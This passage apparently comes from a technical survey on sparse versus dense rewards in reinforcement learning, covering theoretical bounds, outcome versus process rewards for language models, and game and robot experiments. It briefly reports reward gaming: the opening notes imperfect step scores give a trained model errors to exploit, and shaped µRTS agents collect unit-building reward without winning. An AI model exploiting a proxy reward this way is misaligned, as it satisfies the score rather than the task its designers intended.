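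Even an honest and competent overseer may reward the wrong steps. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before reaching an answer, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues note that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. A process reward model adds its own errors to those in its labels, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that adding up imperfect step scores can amplify these errors and give the model being trained something to exploit. Supporters of the safety argument accept some loss of performance in exchange for behavior that the overseer can follow.

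## How large the loss can be in theory

A short calculation shows exactly how much a sparse reward slows learning on the chain of cells. Let n be the number of times in a row the agent must advance. The cells are numbered from 0 to n, and "return" takes the agent back to cell 0. The ten-cell chain in the earlier sections has n = 9.

An agent that presses the two buttons at random is like someone tossing a coin until it lands heads n times in a row. Let E(k) be the average number of presses it takes to advance k times in a row. The agent first needs k − 1 advances in a row and then one more press. Half the time that press completes the run, and half the time the agent has to start again:

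E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½E(k)

This simplifies to E(k) = 2E(k − 1) + 2, so each extra cell roughly doubles the wait, and E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

If we add potential-based shaping with Φ(k) = k − n and no discounting, advancing always gives a reward of 1, and pressing "return" in cell k gives a reward of −k. A learner that tries each button once in each cell and then keeps the one with the larger immediate reward presses "return" at most once per cell. Pressing it in cell k wastes k + 1 steps, one for the press and k to get back. Including the n advances of the final walk, the learner takes at most n(n + 1)/2 + n steps.

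| Advances needed (n) | Random presses, on average | Shaped learner, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 230 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 495 |

This comparison makes shaping look better than it is, because the two columns differ in the learner as well as in the reward.

### Directed exploration

A third agent gets only the sparse reward, but it remembers where each button led and always heads for the nearest button it hasn't tried. It too presses "return" at most once per cell, so it reaches the end of a 20-advance chain within 230 steps. The exponential number of steps therefore comes from exploring at random. The sparse reward only exposes this problem, because it gives a random explorer no feedback for correcting its choices.

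The third agent uses optimism, which means treating an untried action as if it led to the best possible reward. Koenig and Simmons proved in 1993 that giving the same penalty on every step can make a simple learner behave in a similar way. In a deterministic environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, an optimistic algorithm called R-MAX needs at most S × A × H steps.

Optimism also works when transitions involve chance. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, studied tasks whose total reward per episode is at most 1. Their algorithm adds a bonus to its value estimates wherever it has little data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it finds a policy within ε of the best return in about

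SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes. The length of the episode, H, appears only inside the logarithms. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log H, whereas a bound proportional to H would grow a hundredfold. The first term, SA/ε², is what a learner needs even if every episode lasts a single step, so for high accuracy the need to plan ahead adds very little. Other researchers had conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to H. An algorithm from 2020 had already refuted this, but its running time was exponential.

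The theorem is relevant here because it assumes a limit on total reward. Most earlier theory limited the reward on each step to 1/H, which rules out a reward of 1 on a single step. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) had already suggested that long tasks with sparse rewards may not be fundamentally much harder than short ones if the total reward is bounded. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) removed even the logarithmic dependence on H. All these results are measured in episodes, so a longer task still takes more steps.

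The bound also depends on the number of states. Directed exploration saves so many attempts on the chain because the 2²⁰ sequences of 20 presses lead to only 21 cells. Suppose instead that every sequence leads to a different state and only one sequence earns a reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that any algorithm may then have to try about half of the Aᴴ sequences. With two buttons and 20 presses, that is about 524,000 attempts.

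### What shaping can still save

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners usually shape the reward, even though good exploration methods exist, because even the best general method may have to visit every state at least once, which takes too long in a large environment. By shaping the reward, a designer can rule out parts of the environment in advance.

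In their analysis, the hint is an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value V*(s), accurate to within a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

They used Ṽ to modify an optimistic algorithm called UCBVI, rather than adding Ṽ to the reward. They made the exploration bonus in each state proportional to Ṽ, whereas the original scales it to the largest return that any task of that length could have. They also capped the algorithm's value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

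The cap reduces how much the algorithm has to explore. Suppose a junction in a maze has an optimal value of 50, and one of its exits is a one-way door to a room with Ṽ = 20. If β is 1.5, the room's value is capped at 30. The optimistic estimate for the junction's best exit stays at 50 or more, so the algorithm stops using the door after a limited number of visits and never has to explore the rooms beyond it. If β is 3, the cap is 60, which is more than 50, so the algorithm has to explore beyond the door.

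Gupta and colleagues used this to bound regret, the total return an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. Over K episodes, the main term of the bound for ordinary UCBVI grows with √(SAK). With the hint, S is replaced by the number of states that the cap cannot rule out, and the regret from ruling out the others grows only logarithmically with K. If the hint eliminates half of the states, the agent needs about half as many episodes to reach the same average regret.

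They tested the method on small mazes, with hints made by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. With β at 1.5 and 1.9, the algorithm with both changes had the lowest regret in every maze, and the cap usually helped more than the rescaled bonus. The hint helped much more in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end, than in a single corridor, which has no wrong half to avoid exploring. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, especially in corridors, where a bad estimate can lie on the only route to the goal.

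These gains apply to an algorithm that already explores well and can store every state in a table. The hints that produced them were also built from the true answer.

### When random exploration is good enough

The most widely used algorithms, such as PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network), explore more or less at random, yet they solve many tasks for which the worst-case bound is extremely large. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated every state and transition of 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 MiniGrid mazes. Some had tens of millions of states.

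They found that in about two-thirds of these environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that turns out best when all later actions are random. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved within 5 million steps, and of 24 of the 60 it didn't solve.

A simple algorithm makes use of this property. At each position, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each attempt with random actions, repeats this m times per sequence and commits to the first action of the best sequence. With H positions, Aᵏ sequences and H steps per attempt, the total is H²Aᵏm steps. This equals H² times A to the power of

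k + log_A m

Laidlaw and colleagues call this exponent, under the best choice of k and m, the effective horizon. It measures how far ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play becomes an adequate guide.

Three versions of a 20-step task with two buttons show how the reward affects it:

- **Only the complete right sequence earns 1.** After a correct first press, random play succeeds once in 2¹⁹ attempts, or about once in 524,000. The algorithm needs roughly that many attempts to notice that the press was correct, and the effective horizon is about 20.
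- **Every right press earns 1 until the first mistake.** A correct first press is then worth about 2 on average under random play, and a wrong one is worth 0. A few attempts reveal the difference, so the effective horizon is close to 1.
- **The agent receives the same total, but only at the end.** The averages don't change, so neither does the effective horizon.

A delayed score can therefore be easy to learn from if it is graded, as in the arm-reaching task that penalizes distance only on the last step. Learning is slow when the reward is all-or-nothing and random play almost never earns it.

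The effective horizon predicted learning times well. Its bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's learning time and 0.74 with DQN's, about as high as the correlation between the two algorithms' own times (0.77). The worst-case bound's correlations were only 0.24 and 0.15. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case is about 10²⁵ steps.

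#### Predicting the effect of shaping

Laidlaw and colleagues also made 77 versions of the MiniGrid mazes with potential-based shaping and compared the predicted change in learning time with the measured one.

| Basis of the prediction | PPO: correlation | PPO: typical error | DQN: correlation | DQN: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | factor of 2.4 | 0.35 | factor of 12 |
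| Effective planning window | 0.20 | factor of 2.1 | 0.70 | factor of 12 |
| Bounds that ignore the reward | 0 | factor of 1.3 | 0 | factor of 1.9 |

They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, but these numbers support a weaker claim. The effective horizon was the better of the two reward-based measures for PPO, but for DQN it did much worse than the effective planning window, which ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps.

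The bound in the last row doesn't depend on the reward, so it predicts that shaping changes nothing. This prediction had the smallest typical error for both algorithms, and half of the measured changes were no larger than a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. Shaping can reduce an exponential learning time to a short one on the chain, but it made only a modest difference in most of these mazes. The measurement may understate the benefit, because a ratio of learning times can't include a maze that an algorithm solved only with shaping.

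The analysis covers only deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions. It also leaves out generalization, which lets a neural network apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

### One score per episode or one per step

An algorithm that averages many attempts can learn as well from a graded total at the end of an episode as from separate rewards. Other researchers have asked how far this extends, using models in which every step has a true reward. They compare a learner that observes each reward with one that observes only a single score for the whole episode. Neither learner deals with a proxy, so they differ only in the information they receive.

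#### Learning from recorded attempts

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with its total reward. The learner can fit a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its total, and then apply any method designed for step rewards. They proved that this multiplies the amount of data needed, compared with having the true step rewards, by at most a polynomial in the episode length H.

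The proof depends on how well the recorded attempts cover what a good policy would do. Suppose the state is just the step number, the recorded agent pressed one of two buttons at random at each of 20 steps, and the best policy is one particular sequence of presses. That whole sequence occurs in about one in a million recorded attempts, but each correct press occurs in half of them. Jia and colleagues showed that covering the individual presses is enough.

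The Markov property limits how much errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out in the recorded attempts and then add up under a new policy. Once the agent is in a given state, what it did earlier does not affect what happens next, so an error that varied in the first part of an attempt would not reliably be cancelled by an opposite error in the second. Such errors would therefore show up as a poor fit to the recorded totals.

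Jia and colleagues also proved that scoring steps by progress, as Setlur and colleagues do, doesn't change which policy is best, while scoring each step by the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy.

#### Learning while exploring

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that collects its own data. Its bound depends on coverability, which measures how hard it is for one set of visits to represent everything that the available policies might do. With S states and A actions, coverability is at most S × A. When it is small, a learner that gets one score per episode needs only about H times as many episodes as one that gets a score per step. However, the learner has to estimate the rewards and plan its exploration together, because if it fits the rewards first and then explores, it can get permanently stuck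 where it gathers no useful data.

They also constructed a two-step task in which having only one score per episode makes learning much slower. The learner knows all the transitions in advance, but the reward depends on d unknown numbers. If it sees a reward for each step, it needs about d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best return. If it sees only the total, the number of episodes grows exponentially with d, even for ε = 0.1.

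Even an exact total can hide information. If the first step gives a reward of 0.5 + x and the second gives 0.5 − x, x can be worked out from either reward, but the total is always 1. The hard task is as difficult as a known one-step problem in which the reward is constant unless the choice is almost right. When the choice has many dimensions, nearly every option gives that same constant reward.

#### Pass-or-fail scores for parts of an episode

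*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies the range between one score per episode and one per step by dividing each episode into m equal segments and giving a score at the end of each. It compares two kinds of score. One is the sum of the rewards in the segment, x. The other is a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up rises with x along the S-shaped sigmoid curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

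With sums, using more segments barely helped. The learner gets more scores, but each one covers a shorter stretch, and for estimating the return of a whole episode these two effects cancel. With thumbs up or down, the regret contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward possible on one step. For episodes of 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, this factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰ with one segment, 3.5 with 20 and 1.3 with 100. Du and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. Their simulations followed the same pattern, with regret falling steeply as they added segments in the thumbs-up version and hardly changing in the version with sums.

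This happens because the curve is flat at both ends. Segments with total rewards of 10 and 8 get a thumbs up 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so the learner can hardly tell them apart. With segments a tenth as long, the totals are 1 and 0.8 and the rates are 73% and 69%.

In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved that an agent can learn from a single pass-or-fail label per episode. In their version, the agent tries to maximize the chance of a pass, and the bound on its regret grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. But the bound also includes a factor for how flat the same S-shaped curve is, and that factor can be exponential in the size of the unknown reward parameters.

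#### Why the results differ

| Work | Type of score | Main assumption | Cost of seeing only one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Recorded data cover the relevant states and actions | Polynomial in H |
| Chen and colleagues, general bound | Sum of step rewards | Low coverability | About a factor of H |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step task | Sum of step rewards | Only the form of the reward makes the task easy | Exponential in d |
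| Du and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Few enough states and actions for a table | Little or none |
| Du and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | Few enough states and actions for a table | Exponential in H·r_max |

The favorable results share two conditions. The first is that the learner can visit, or already has data on, every state and action that matters. The second is that the score is a sum, so a better action anywhere raises it. The two-step task lacks the first condition. Its coverability must be exponentially large, since otherwise the general bound would imply that the task is easy. A learner with step rewards doesn't have to search all the choices because the rewards follow a simple formula, but adding them together hides that formula. The thumbs-up model lacks the second condition, because beyond a certain point a better action hardly changes the score.

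Training a language model with outcome rewards tends to lack both. The score is usually pass or fail, and the state is the whole text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early token never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, covering the states then means covering whole attempts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm with only outcome rewards can't avoid this burden, which can reach 2ᴴ checks for answers of H bits.

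The size of the loss depends on the starting model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyzed a simplified language model in which each prompt has one correct response and only the last layer learns. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α, which is close to the best any method can do. If the model guesses at random among k tokens at each of N positions, 1/α is kᴺ.

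A reward that checks the text after every token removes the exponential factor. A combination lock with ten dials has 10¹⁰ settings, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a person needs at most 100 tries. In experiments by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, on prompts where the chance of success started near zero, training with outcome rewards left it at zero, while training with step checks raised it. Their step checks were always right, unlike the scores of the learned process reward models in the previous section.

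### The information in a pass-or-fail result

Information theory offers a rough way to measure the same problem. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the standard formula for the average information in a result that has probability p of being a pass:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The result of an attempt carries at most 1 bit of information, when the probability of success p is 0.5. It carries about 0.62 bits at p = 0.156, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME 2024, and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001, because the result is almost always failure. Sixteen attempts at p = 0.001 carry 0.18 bits in total, and there is about a 98% chance that all of them fail.

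Step labels can carry much more information than the final result. Suppose a solution has ten steps and each has an even chance of going wrong, so that about one solution in a thousand succeeds. The final result then carries 0.011 bits on average, while a label that identifies the first wrong step carries about 2 bits, nearly 180 times as much.

More bits do not always mean faster learning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that a written demonstration contains many bits, most of them irrelevant to success, whereas a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to the task. Similarly, a random potential produces a reward that varies on every step but carries no information about where the goal is.

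The count also leaves out what an agent learns from sources other than the reward. On the 20-advance chain, the optimistic agent receives no reward before its first success, but it still reaches that success within 230 steps because it learns where the buttons lead. A language model working on a math problem has nothing similar to learn, because it already knows that writing a token adds that token to the text. Unless a compiler or another tool returns a message, the score is the only new information it receives.

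## How large the loss is in games and robots

In theory, the slowdown from a sparse reward can range from almost nothing to exponential. Experiments on games and robots cover nearly the whole range. Some agents with a sparse reward eventually performed better than agents with a dense one, while others never learned the task. The most informative experiments change only the reward and keep the task and the algorithm fixed, although few do so completely.

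### Rewards for winning

An early comparison comes from Dota 2, a video game in which players fight for control of a map. OpenAI trained a bot for one-on-one matches with a shaped reward, which added reward for kills and similar events, and in 2017 the bot beat the world's top professionals. In a separate experiment, OpenAI (2018) trained a one-on-one bot with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Training was about ten times slower, and progress stalled for a while midway. The bot reached 70 on the TrueSkill rating scale, about the level of a semi-professional, while OpenAI's best shaped bot had reached 90.

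OpenAI listed this among its surprising findings because the bot did so well. The comparison is loose because it is between a single experiment and OpenAI's best bot. The bot also learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and a reward for winning can be much sparser when the opponent is fixed.

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used PPO to train ten agents on each reward they compared. The agents played against a fixed opponent in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build combat units and attack each other. The sparse reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Agents trained on it averaged −0.07, even though the opponent chose its moves at random, with a bias toward useful ones.

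The shaped reward raised the average only to 0.08, because the agents learned to collect reward without winning. This reward gave 7 for each combat unit built but only 5 for winning the match, with smaller amounts for gathering resources and attacking. One agent built up its forces and still had not won after 6,000 time steps.

Shaping helped much more on an easier task, in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for each combat unit it built. To build any, it first had to gather resources and construct a barracks. Agents with only the sparse reward built practically no units, while agents with extra reward for the earlier steps built 9.57 on average. The shaped agents still gathered all the available resources before building their first unit, which would leave them exposed to an early attack.

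### Tasks that already give frequent feedback

Shaping helps less when the original reward already varies from step to step. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward was dense and included action terms, such as a penalty for torque. They added hints, either as direct rewards or as potentials, to keep the body upright, at a height of 0.6 m, and with the legs symmetrical.

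Over ten PPO runs of each version, the potentials improved speed and final performance only slightly, but they cut the variance between runs by about half, from 2.03 with the basic reward to 0.95.

The larger benefit was that the potentials were easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance was far less sensitive to the weight when the hint was a potential than when it was a direct reward. A large direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. They set γ to 1 in the shaping formula, which made training more stable but gave up the theory's exact guarantee.

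A delayed reward can also contain much of the information in a dense one. In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) withheld the usual dense reward in six simulated movement tasks and gave the agent the accumulated total every 20 steps. They call this reward sparse, but its size still varies with how well the agent performs.

Memarian and colleagues' method trains a neural network to score each step. The network learns to give higher total scores to past attempts that earned more reward, and the agent then learns from these scores instead of the delayed reward. They ran each version five times with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. The agent learned faster from the scores than from the delayed reward on all six tasks. It also learned about as fast as it did from the original dense reward on every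 task except HalfCheetah, which involves a two-legged runner. On Swimmer, the final policy was better than the one trained on the dense reward.

### Slower learning with a better result

In their study of minimum-time tasks, Vasan and colleagues found that a dense reward can win on speed and lose on final performance. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a large or a small target, with 30 SAC runs for each of these rewards:

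- **Distance:** minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it, in episodes of 1,000 steps.
- **Contact:** +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1,000 steps.
- **Time cost:** −1 per step until the fingertip comes almost to rest inside the target, which ends the episode.

The arm learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the time cost. But after training, the time-cost policies reached the large target about three times as fast as the others, and the small target about twice as fast. They also stayed on the target longer. Vasan and colleagues found that, on the small target, the time-cost policies earned more of the distance reward than the policies trained on it.

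Part of the difference may come from the episode rules rather than the reward. An agent that arrives a step later loses at least one point under all three rewards, so they all favor a fast approach. But in an episode of 1,000 steps, a trained arm spends most of its time at the target. With the time penalty, the episode ends on arrival and the arm starts a new approach, so it gets more practice at reaching. Vasan and colleagues did not test the reward and the episode rules separately.

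They also trained two physical robot arms and two small wheeled robots from camera images, with the time cost as the only reward. Each robot had five training runs, with roughly one to four and a half hours of experience per run, not counting resets, and all four learned their tasks. On the two arms, the time-cost policies stayed on target longer than policies trained on a dense reward but reached it only slightly faster, so most of the large advantage seen in simulation had disappeared.

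### Learned rewards in 2026

Much of the recent work on robots tries to produce a dense reward without designing it by hand. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, start from a robot policy that already succeeds sometimes. They train a classifier to tell steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones, and use it to compute

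r = r_outcome + λ log (w⁺ / w⁻)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ measure how common the current state and action are at this point in successful and failed attempts, and λ is a weight. If 40% of successes and 10% of failures include the step, the logarithm is about 1.4. The method limits the size of the logarithm so that no single step can dominate. The classifier also takes the action as input, so this reward depends on the action as well as the state.

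Tsao and colleagues proved that maximizing this reward also maximizes the chance of success if the transitions are deterministic and the program counts visits separately for each time step. Their experiments used one classifier for all time steps, so the proof doesn't cover the experiments exactly.

The benefit of the process reward varied widely even within this one paper. On four simulated household tasks, the starting policy was π0, a large model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Its initial success rates were 10–30%, and the process reward halved the number of steps it needed to reach 90%. On three simulated kitchen tasks with a different starting policy, the process reward raised success to about 90%, while the outcome reward alone led to no improvement. A physical robot arm learned all three of its tasks with the process reward, reaching over 80% success, but only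 one with the outcome reward alone.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gets its dense reward from a model that processes images and text. Given two pictures of a simulated robot arm, the model picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its output, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, becomes the potential. The potential is zero at the end of an episode, as Grześ's rule requires.

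In five SAC runs per task, many agents with only the sparse reward never reached the goal, but those that found it by chance quickly learned to repeat it. With the learned potential, every run on two tabletop tasks came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. On one of them, pressing a button, agents did better with the potential than with a dense reward that experts had designed.

The model's answers didn't have to be very accurate. On the button task, the model chose the right picture 59% of the time, where always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which adds such a learned score directly to the reward, interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks. In a further test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko controlled how accurate the answers were. Agents learned clearly faster when accuracy was 60% or higher. Even agents guided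 by answers that were always wrong eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because they explored more.

Expert dense rewards fail in other ways too. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) describes a drawer task in which the expert reward draws the gripper toward the handle. The gripper can end up pushing against the outside of the handle, where it can't pull the drawer open.

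A sparse reward may also slow learning without lowering final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation for scattering measurements. The agent learned more slowly with a sparse reward of −1 per step and 100 for success than with a dense reward that included the same success bonus. In the five-run comparison, it performed equally well with either reward by the end of training.

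### The comparisons side by side

Few of these studies report how many steps each agent needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so most of the entries for speed show only which agent learned faster.

| Study and task | Rewards compared | Algorithm and runs | Speed | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one-on-one Dota 2 | Win or loss; shaped | PPO, one experiment | Win or loss about 10 times slower | Rating of 70; 90 |
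| Huang and Ontañón: building combat units | Sparse; shaped | PPO, 10 runs | Sparse never learned | 0.00 units; 9.57 |
| Huang and Ontañón: full match | Sparse; shaped | PPO, 10 runs | Neither learned to win reliably | −0.07; 0.08 |
| Memarian and colleagues: six movement tasks | Delayed; learned dense | SAC, 5 runs | Delayed slower on all six | Learned dense close to the original dense reward on most tasks |
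| Jeon and colleagues: humanoid running | Dense; dense plus potentials | PPO, 10 runs | Potentials slightly faster | Potentials slightly better |
| Vasan and colleagues: simulated reaching | Time cost; distance | SAC, 30 runs | Time cost slower | Time-cost policies reach the target 2–3 times sooner |
| Tsao and colleagues: π0 on four tasks | Outcome; outcome plus process | DSRL, 3 runs | Outcome alone needs about twice the steps to reach 90% | At least 90% for both |
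| Tsao and colleagues: three tasks on a physical arm | Outcome; outcome plus process | DSRL | Outcome alone failed on two tasks | Over 80% with the process reward |
| Müller and Kudenko: robot arm tasks | Sparse; sparse plus potentials | SAC, 5 runs | Many sparse runs never reached the goal | Higher average return with potentials |

DSRL, the algorithm in two of the rows, leaves the original robot policy unchanged and learns to choose the noise that the policy turns into actions.

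### Why the ratios differ so much

Much of the variation in the loss depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. At one extreme, the µRTS agents never built a combat unit. At the other, a robot model in *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had learned from demonstrations and already succeeded 89.0% of the time on long household tasks. Ordinary PPO raised this to 95.4%, so even a perfect dense reward could have added less than five percentage points. *DenseReward* (2026) also fine-tuned a model that had already trained on the benchmark, and reports only "competitive or improved" results from adding a dense reward to the sparse one.

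When the first success depends on luck, an average over runs can mislead. Suppose two of five runs find the goal and learn quickly, and the other three never find it. The average success rate levels off at 40%, so the number of steps to reach 50% is infinite, even though the two successful runs may have learned as fast as any run with a shaped reward.

The time limit on each attempt affects how often random actions reach the target. Before training one of their physical robot arms, Vasan and colleagues counted how often this happened in 20,000 steps. It happened 13.0 times on average with a 6-second limit, and 7.8 times with a 30-second limit. A longer limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but also lets it stay stuck in an unhelpful position for longer.

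They consider ten arrivals in 20,000 steps enough for learning. At that rate, the last 100,000 steps in the agent's memory contain about 50 arrivals. The algorithm learns from 256 remembered steps at a time, so about one batch in eight includes an arrival. The same task with the same reward can therefore look easy or hopeless depending on when the program resets the robot.

Dense rewards vary just as much. In the MiniGrid study, one potential helped agents cross the lava while another more than doubled their early deaths. *SLOPE* (2026) found that learned potentials sped up learning even on eight tasks that already had dense rewards. A ratio between sparse and dense rewards therefore applies only to the dense reward tested, which may be far from the best available.

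Tuning can bias these comparisons in either direction. Jeon and colleagues tuned the basic reward until the robot ran reasonably well, and then tuned both kinds of hint. Vasan and colleagues used the same algorithm settings for all three rewards, which is even-handed, but those settings may suit one reward better than another. They also cite research showing that designers who adjust a dense reward by trial and error can overfit it to one algorithm. This may be why simple distance rewards failed completely in the hindsight replay experiments.

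The choice of score can change which reward looks better. On the two-jointed arm, the distance reward leads to faster learning, but the time penalty produces a faster trained arm. In µRTS, the shaped agents would score very well on their own reward, although they hardly ever won. The fairest measure is performance on the original task, which Müller and Kudenko used when they scored every agent on the discounted sparse reward.

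### Starting dense and ending sparse

A designer can try to get the speed of a dense reward and the final policy of a sparse one by using them in turn. The simplest schedule is

r = r_sparse + α r_dense

with a weight α that starts high and falls to 0 during training. *CooT* (2025) describes this practice in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the sparse reward comes only when the players deliver a finished soup. Early in training, extra rewards for intermediate steps guide the agents' exploration. By the end, only the delivery counts.

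Lowering α makes the proxy worth less relative to winning. Suppose a µRTS agent always gets 5 for winning and 7α for each combat unit. At α = 1, one unit is worth more than a win. At α = 0.1, it takes eight units to exceed a win, and at α = 0, units earn nothing. But the agent has to be winning sometimes by the time α reaches 0, because it will get no other useful feedback.

Huang and Ontañón reduced the guidance differently. Their main agent learns only from the sparse reward throughout, while a helper agent learns from the shaped reward. The helper chooses the action on 95% of steps at first, and this share later falls to zero. Both agents learn from the same games, with a correction for actions the other chose.

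The experiments compared three schedules for reducing the guidance. The short one began reducing it after 0.8 million steps and ended it 1 million steps later. The long one began after 2 million steps and ended it 7 million steps later. The third kept half of the helper's choices to the end. The guided agents in this table also skipped updates from any batch of games that contained no reward.

| Training | Combat units built | Average match result |
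|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short schedule | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long schedule | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Half of the guidance kept | 9.36 | 0.30 |

With the long schedule, agents nearly always learned to win by attacking early with their workers, and one was about to win after only 440 time steps. The short schedule ended before the agents could win reliably. On the task of building combat units, however, the short schedule led to better habits. Agents trained on it built units while still gathering resources, whereas agents on the long schedule kept the helper's habit of gathering everything first.

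These results vary a lot between runs and depend on details such as the rule for skipping batches. Without that rule, the long schedule's average match result was only 0.11. Huang and Ontañón call their evidence on the rule inconclusive, since the rule made the same schedule worse at building combat units.

Another option is to train two agents in sequence. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) first trains a simulated driver, the teacher, on a dense reward until it stops improving. It then transfers what the teacher has learned about the environment to a student that trains on the sparse reward. The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's driving, which the dense reward may have distorted.

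Some schedules run in the opposite direction. A learned dense reward is least reliable at the start of training, when the agent has collected little data. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) found that applying this reward at full strength from the first episode slowed learning on a simulated pushing task, compared with schedules that varied its strength during training. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) begins with the basic task reward and adds the remaining terms later. It predicts that a sudden switch could destabilize the agent's value estimates and that a very gradual one would waste computation.

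## What action terms add and take away

Many reward functions also penalize the agent on the way to the goal. A time penalty subtracts the same small amount on every step. Researchers often call it an action penalty, but strictly speaking it is not an action term, because it is the same whatever the agent does. An effort penalty grows with the size of the action, like the penalty for throttle in the continuous mountain car task. A designer can also penalize one particular action, such as pressing "return" on the chain.

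These penalties affect learning speed very differently. Suppose a Q-learning agent on the chain must advance 20 times in a row to earn a reward of 1. Its Q-values all start at 0, it always takes the action with the highest value, and it breaks ties at random.

| Charge added to the goal reward | Steps to first reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 2,097,150 on average |
| Time cost: 1 for every press | At most 650 |
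| Effort cost: 0.01 for "advance", nothing for "return" | Never, except for a chance of about 1 in 524,000 |
| Penalty: 0.1 for "return" | At most 230 |

### Time costs

When only reaching the goal earns a reward, every value in the table stays at 0 until the first success. The agent has no record of which actions it has tried, so it chooses at random. Earlier research had concluded that such learners need exponentially many steps unless they have extra exploration mechanisms. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the reward or the initial values is enough to avoid this exponential growth.

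With a time cost of 1 and no discounting, the agent corrects its table after each step as follows:

Q(s, a) ← −1 + max Q(s′, a′)

The next table tracks an agent that must advance three times from cell 0 on a short chain. Ties always go to "return", the worse choice.

| Press | Cell | Value of "return" | Value of "advance" | Button pressed | Its new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | return | −1 |
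| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | advance | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | return | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | return | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | −1 | advance | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 | advance | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | return | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | −1 | advance | −2 |
| 9 | 1 | −2 | −1 | advance | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | 0 | advance | −1 (goal) |

The first press of a button always lowers its value below 0, so an untried button, still at 0, looks better than one the agent has already used. The low values also spread backwards, so a button that leads to well-explored cells gets a lower value than one that leads to a cell with untried buttons.

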